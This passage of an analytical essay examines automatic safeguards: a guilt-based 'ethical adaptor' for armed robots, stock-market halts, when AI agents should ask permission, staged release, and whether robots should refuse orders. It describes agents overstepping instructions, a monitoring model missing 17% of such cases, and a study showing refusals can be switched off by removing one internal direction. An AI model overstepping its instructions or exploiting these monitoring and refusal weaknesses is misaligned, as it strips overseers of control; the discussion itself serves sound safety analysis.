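Arkin and Patrick Ulam added a second device, which they described in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). It keeps a running total called "guilt", although its designers do not suggest that the robot feels any. After each strike, the robot estimates the damage from its sensors and from reports by people nearby. If the damage is significantly worse than it predicted, the total rises:

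new guilt = old guilt + *a* × (sum of each kind of harm × its weight)

The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The full formula also includes criticism from operators and a threshold for each robot, but the published example omits both. The weights in that example are 1 for each civilian casualty, 50 for each step by which civilian casualties exceed the permitted level, and 25 for each step of excessive damage to buildings. Any friendly casualty immediately raises guilt to its maximum of 100.

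A robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance (*a* = 0.75) drops a guided bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. It kills two and badly damages a building:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeds the limit for bombs, the most destructive class of weapon on board, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again harms more civilians than it predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. Arkin and colleagues give no figures for the second strike. One unexpected casualty and one damaged building would add 57 and bring the total to 114.75.

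With these weights, the adaptor responds mainly to casualties the robot didn't predict, so it would do little about a planned massacre. Suppose the commander's settings permit ten civilian casualties per strike and the robot predicts exactly ten each time. Even if every strike counted towards guilt, each would add only 7.5, and the robot could harm 130 civilians before the 14th strike took its guilt past 100. On a mission of high importance, where *a* is 0.5, the first bomb in the example would add only 38.5. The designers chose all these values arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism could work, and a real army could choose others.

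The adaptor cannot act before the first mistake, because it responds only to damage that has already happened. In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) makes this objection and asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it learned enough to avoid new ones. He wrongly describes the guilt as simply on or off, when it rises by degrees, but his objection about timing is sound. The governor is supposed to prevent the first mistake, but in the example it relied on the same wrong prediction of no civilian harm. People can also feel guilty before they act, and avoid doing something because they know they would regret it.

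After the first mistake, the adaptor depends on somebody seeing the harm. In the simulation, ground forces found the two dead civilians. A robot that bombed a building and flew away might never learn who was inside. The adaptor also disarms the robot without making it better at recognising civilians. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it.

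If 1,000 robots had the same flaw and each kept its own total, each could make a first mistake before its total restrained it. Sharing the total would let one robot's mistake restrain the other 999, but a single false report of civilian deaths could then disarm them all.

### Limits and halts in place of alarm

The evidence from markets is much better, because they have used automatic safeguards for years. In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed preset limits. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight Capital, whose software did not enforce the limit on its account.

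In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (2024), the bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. The trader had also seen a long list of warnings, but could dismiss it without reading to the end. Those warnings relied on a person becoming alarmed, and they stopped none of the order. A limit strict enough to stop the whole order might occasionally block a large sale that somebody needs to make.

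Trading halts apply to the whole market rather than to one broker. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the system introduced after the Flash Crash. Exchanges set a band around each security's average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes. For the most heavily traded securities, the band extended 10% above and below the average in the first 15 minutes of the day and 5% for most of the rest.

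This is close to the interrupt that Simon identified with emotion, except that it stops everyone at once.

#### 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as soon as American markets opened. The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like company shares but typically represent a basket of other investments. Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs had at least one trading halt. There were 1,278 trading halts across all securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

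Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of these halts came while prices were rising from their lows. One reason was a second safeguard at NYSE Arca, an exchange that specialises in such funds, which limited how far the price could move when trading resumed. The limit was 1% for funds priced above $50. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (Federal Register, 2015), the exchange conceded that its limits were "too narrow" and proposed raising this limit to 3%.

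The two safeguards could work against each other. Suppose a fund is worth $95, but panic selling has driven its price down to $70 and triggered a trading halt. Buyers would be willing to pay $95.

1. With the 1% limit, trading can resume at no more than $70.70.
2. The price jumps 5% to $74.24, which triggers another halt.
3. Trading resumes at $74.98 and the price jumps to $78.73, which triggers a third.

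The fund would need six halts, lasting at least half an hour in total, to get back to $95. With a 3% limit it would need four. Anyone who had to sell during that time would have received too little, although nothing was wrong with the fund.

The SEC's staff also concluded that Arca's limits had slowed the rebound, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. ICI, the trade association for American investment funds, thought the halts themselves had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules. ICI had an interest in defending the design of its members' funds, but the 60% figure supports its view.

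Gerig and Murphy found that a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell both contributed to the fall. The halts did not start it, but other safeguards may have made the shortage worse. InvestmentNews reports that nearly half of the shares that ETFs held had not begun trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open, so traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nadig points to two similar funds that fell equally far below their value, though only one held shares listed on that exchange.

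#### March 2020

A different safeguard stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It dates from 1988, and the exchanges revised it after the Flash Crash. As the pandemic spread in March 2020, it halted trading four times in eight trading days. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

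| | Halt began | Fall in the index by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The halts did not prevent further falls, which is unsurprising because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. The working group judged the halts by whether trading became more orderly. Prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

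Its members came from the exchanges, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so they were judging a system they helped to run. Prices might also have settled without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that trading became more expensive. But it also found that the halts brought buyers back, especially for the shares that had fallen furthest, and concluded that the halts helped on balance.

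The halts could also make people sell sooner. A trader who expects trading to stop at 7% may rush to sell at 6%, which economists call the *magnet effect*. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. We would also expect prices to fall faster when very bad news arrives, so this is weak evidence of a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found instead that traders held back just before the halts.

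Even this automatic system relied partly on people. Staff at the Chicago exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading in share-index futures by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

Halts can therefore do much of what alarm does, provided that somebody also designs the restart well. They don't find the cause, but a frightened person may look for it, and a halt gives him 15 minutes to do so.

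### Asking when in doubt

An agent that is unsure about an action can hold off or let a person decide. Asking is worthwhile when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the harm from the delay. Suppose a coding assistant is about to delete a folder that would take ten hours to restore. If there is a 2% chance that somebody needs the folder, deleting it wastes 12 minutes on average (0.02 × 600 minutes). The assistant should ask if an answer takes five minutes, but not if it takes an hour.

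The decision to ask depends on the 2% estimate. If the assistant instead puts the chance at 0.1%, it will expect to lose only about half a minute and won't ask. An agent can doubt itself without being anxious, but it needs a fairly accurate idea of how often it is wrong.

Language models are inconsistent at declining questions they should not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on such questions, including some that lacked essential information. Extra training in reasoning makes models better at solving problems, but it made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. A more capable agent may therefore be less likely to stop.

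Agents can act more safely when told they may stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on simulated tasks with tools such as email and banking. Explicit instructions to quit when a task seemed unsafe raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The safety gain was worth the small loss in helpfulness, but another language model simulated the tools and judged the results, and no real user was waiting for the work.

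Permission requests delay real users, who get used to approving them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. At that rate, a user who gets 30 requests in an afternoon and takes two minutes to answer each one loses an hour and approves about 28 of them, and may well have stopped reading them by the end. Anthropic introduced an option that has a second model check actions in the user's place. This avoids most of the delay, but in a test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the second model missed 17%.

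Making an agent more hesitant in general, as steering did with Mythos Preview, would not solve this problem, because the agent would also ask more unnecessary questions. The person who answers needs information that the agent lacks, and enough time to use it. An expendable robot facing a suspicious car may risk little by holding fire while it asks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and asking someone else could have left too little time to stop a real missile.

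### Varied models and staged release

Buying different models is supposed to prevent joint failures, but it helps less when the models have learned from the same data. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much less. If *n* models are equally accurate and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, averaging their judgments reduces random error as much as this number of independent models would:

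*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Using one method, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models. At that level, nine models would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and 100 to only 2.7. At 0.26, their figure for pairs from different families, nine would be equivalent to about 2.9. A varied fleet is somewhat safer, but a buyer who treats nine suppliers as nine independent checks will be badly overconfident. Each extra model also needs its own testing and repairs, so variety can add ordinary faults while it reduces shared ones.

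Staged release has a better chance of catching a shared flaw. The makers send a new version to a few machines first, watch for problems, and then send it to the rest. CrowdStrike did not do this with its faulty update in 2024, though it has since adopted the practice for such updates. Staged release would almost certainly have helped, since the fault appeared within minutes on the machines that received the update.

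Rarer faults take bigger trials to detect. Suppose a flaw makes each robot fire wrongly about once in 100 days. If an army tries the new version on ten robots for ten days, it has a 37% chance of seeing no wrongful shootings (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 50 robots for ten days, the chance is under 1%, but the trial would cause about five wrongful shootings on average. A fleet of 1,000 would cause about ten a day. And if the flaw appears only on a certain date or when the enemy uses a certain decoy, the trial will probably miss it however many robots take part.

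Releasing software in stages also means running two versions at once. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages, over several days, and its losses began because one server still had the old code. Staging also delays repairs. A patch for a fault like the one at Dhahran should reach every battery as soon as possible, so the makers have to weigh the known danger of the old version against the unknown danger of the new one.

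### Machines that refuse

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a robot should refuse an unethical order and answer with "an unequivocal yes". The governor already provides the basic mechanism, since it can block a shot no matter who ordered it. In their design, one operator can cancel an attack at once, but forcing the robot to fire against its rules takes two people, who must first read and acknowledge each rule they are breaking. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to have no such override.

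Their experiment tested much less than this. One scenario came from footage of an American helicopter crew that was instructed to kill a wounded man. The software correctly showed the user the relevant laws before a similar mission, but this doesn't show that it would make anyone obey them, or that a robot would recognise a wounded man.

Language models give more direct evidence that machines can refuse, since their developers routinely train them to decline harmful requests. But these refusals can be fragile. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 models that anyone can download. Removing one direction from a model's internal activity largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. Anyone with full access to such a model can therefore largely switch off its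 refusals without a persuasive prompt.

One change to a shared program could make every robot in a city obedient, whereas the tsar's officers had no such way to make the Volynsky Regiment obey. Robots would therefore be only as independent in refusing orders as the people who control their program.

An army will want that control for itself. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists among the objections to his proposal that the military may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders. Suppliers may want a say too. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the models for all lawful uses and moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Neither arrangement is reassuring, because a government can remove the setting just when it is needed, and a company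 that controls it can overrule an elected government for its own reasons.

A third option is to require a key from a court or another body outside the chain of command. That would make an unlawful order harder to carry out, provided that the government could not replace the judges or the software. It would not protect against false information. A government that wanted robots to fire on a crowd could add the protesters' faces to a list of enemy fighters, and robots programmed to refuse orders to kill civilians would not detect a violation.

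Mistaken refusals could be dangerous too. If an enemy painted red crosses on its tanks, a whole fleet of robots might stop defending a town at the same moment. A soldier who saw the tanks open fire would probably ignore the crosses, but the robots would need a rule that someone had thought to write in advance.
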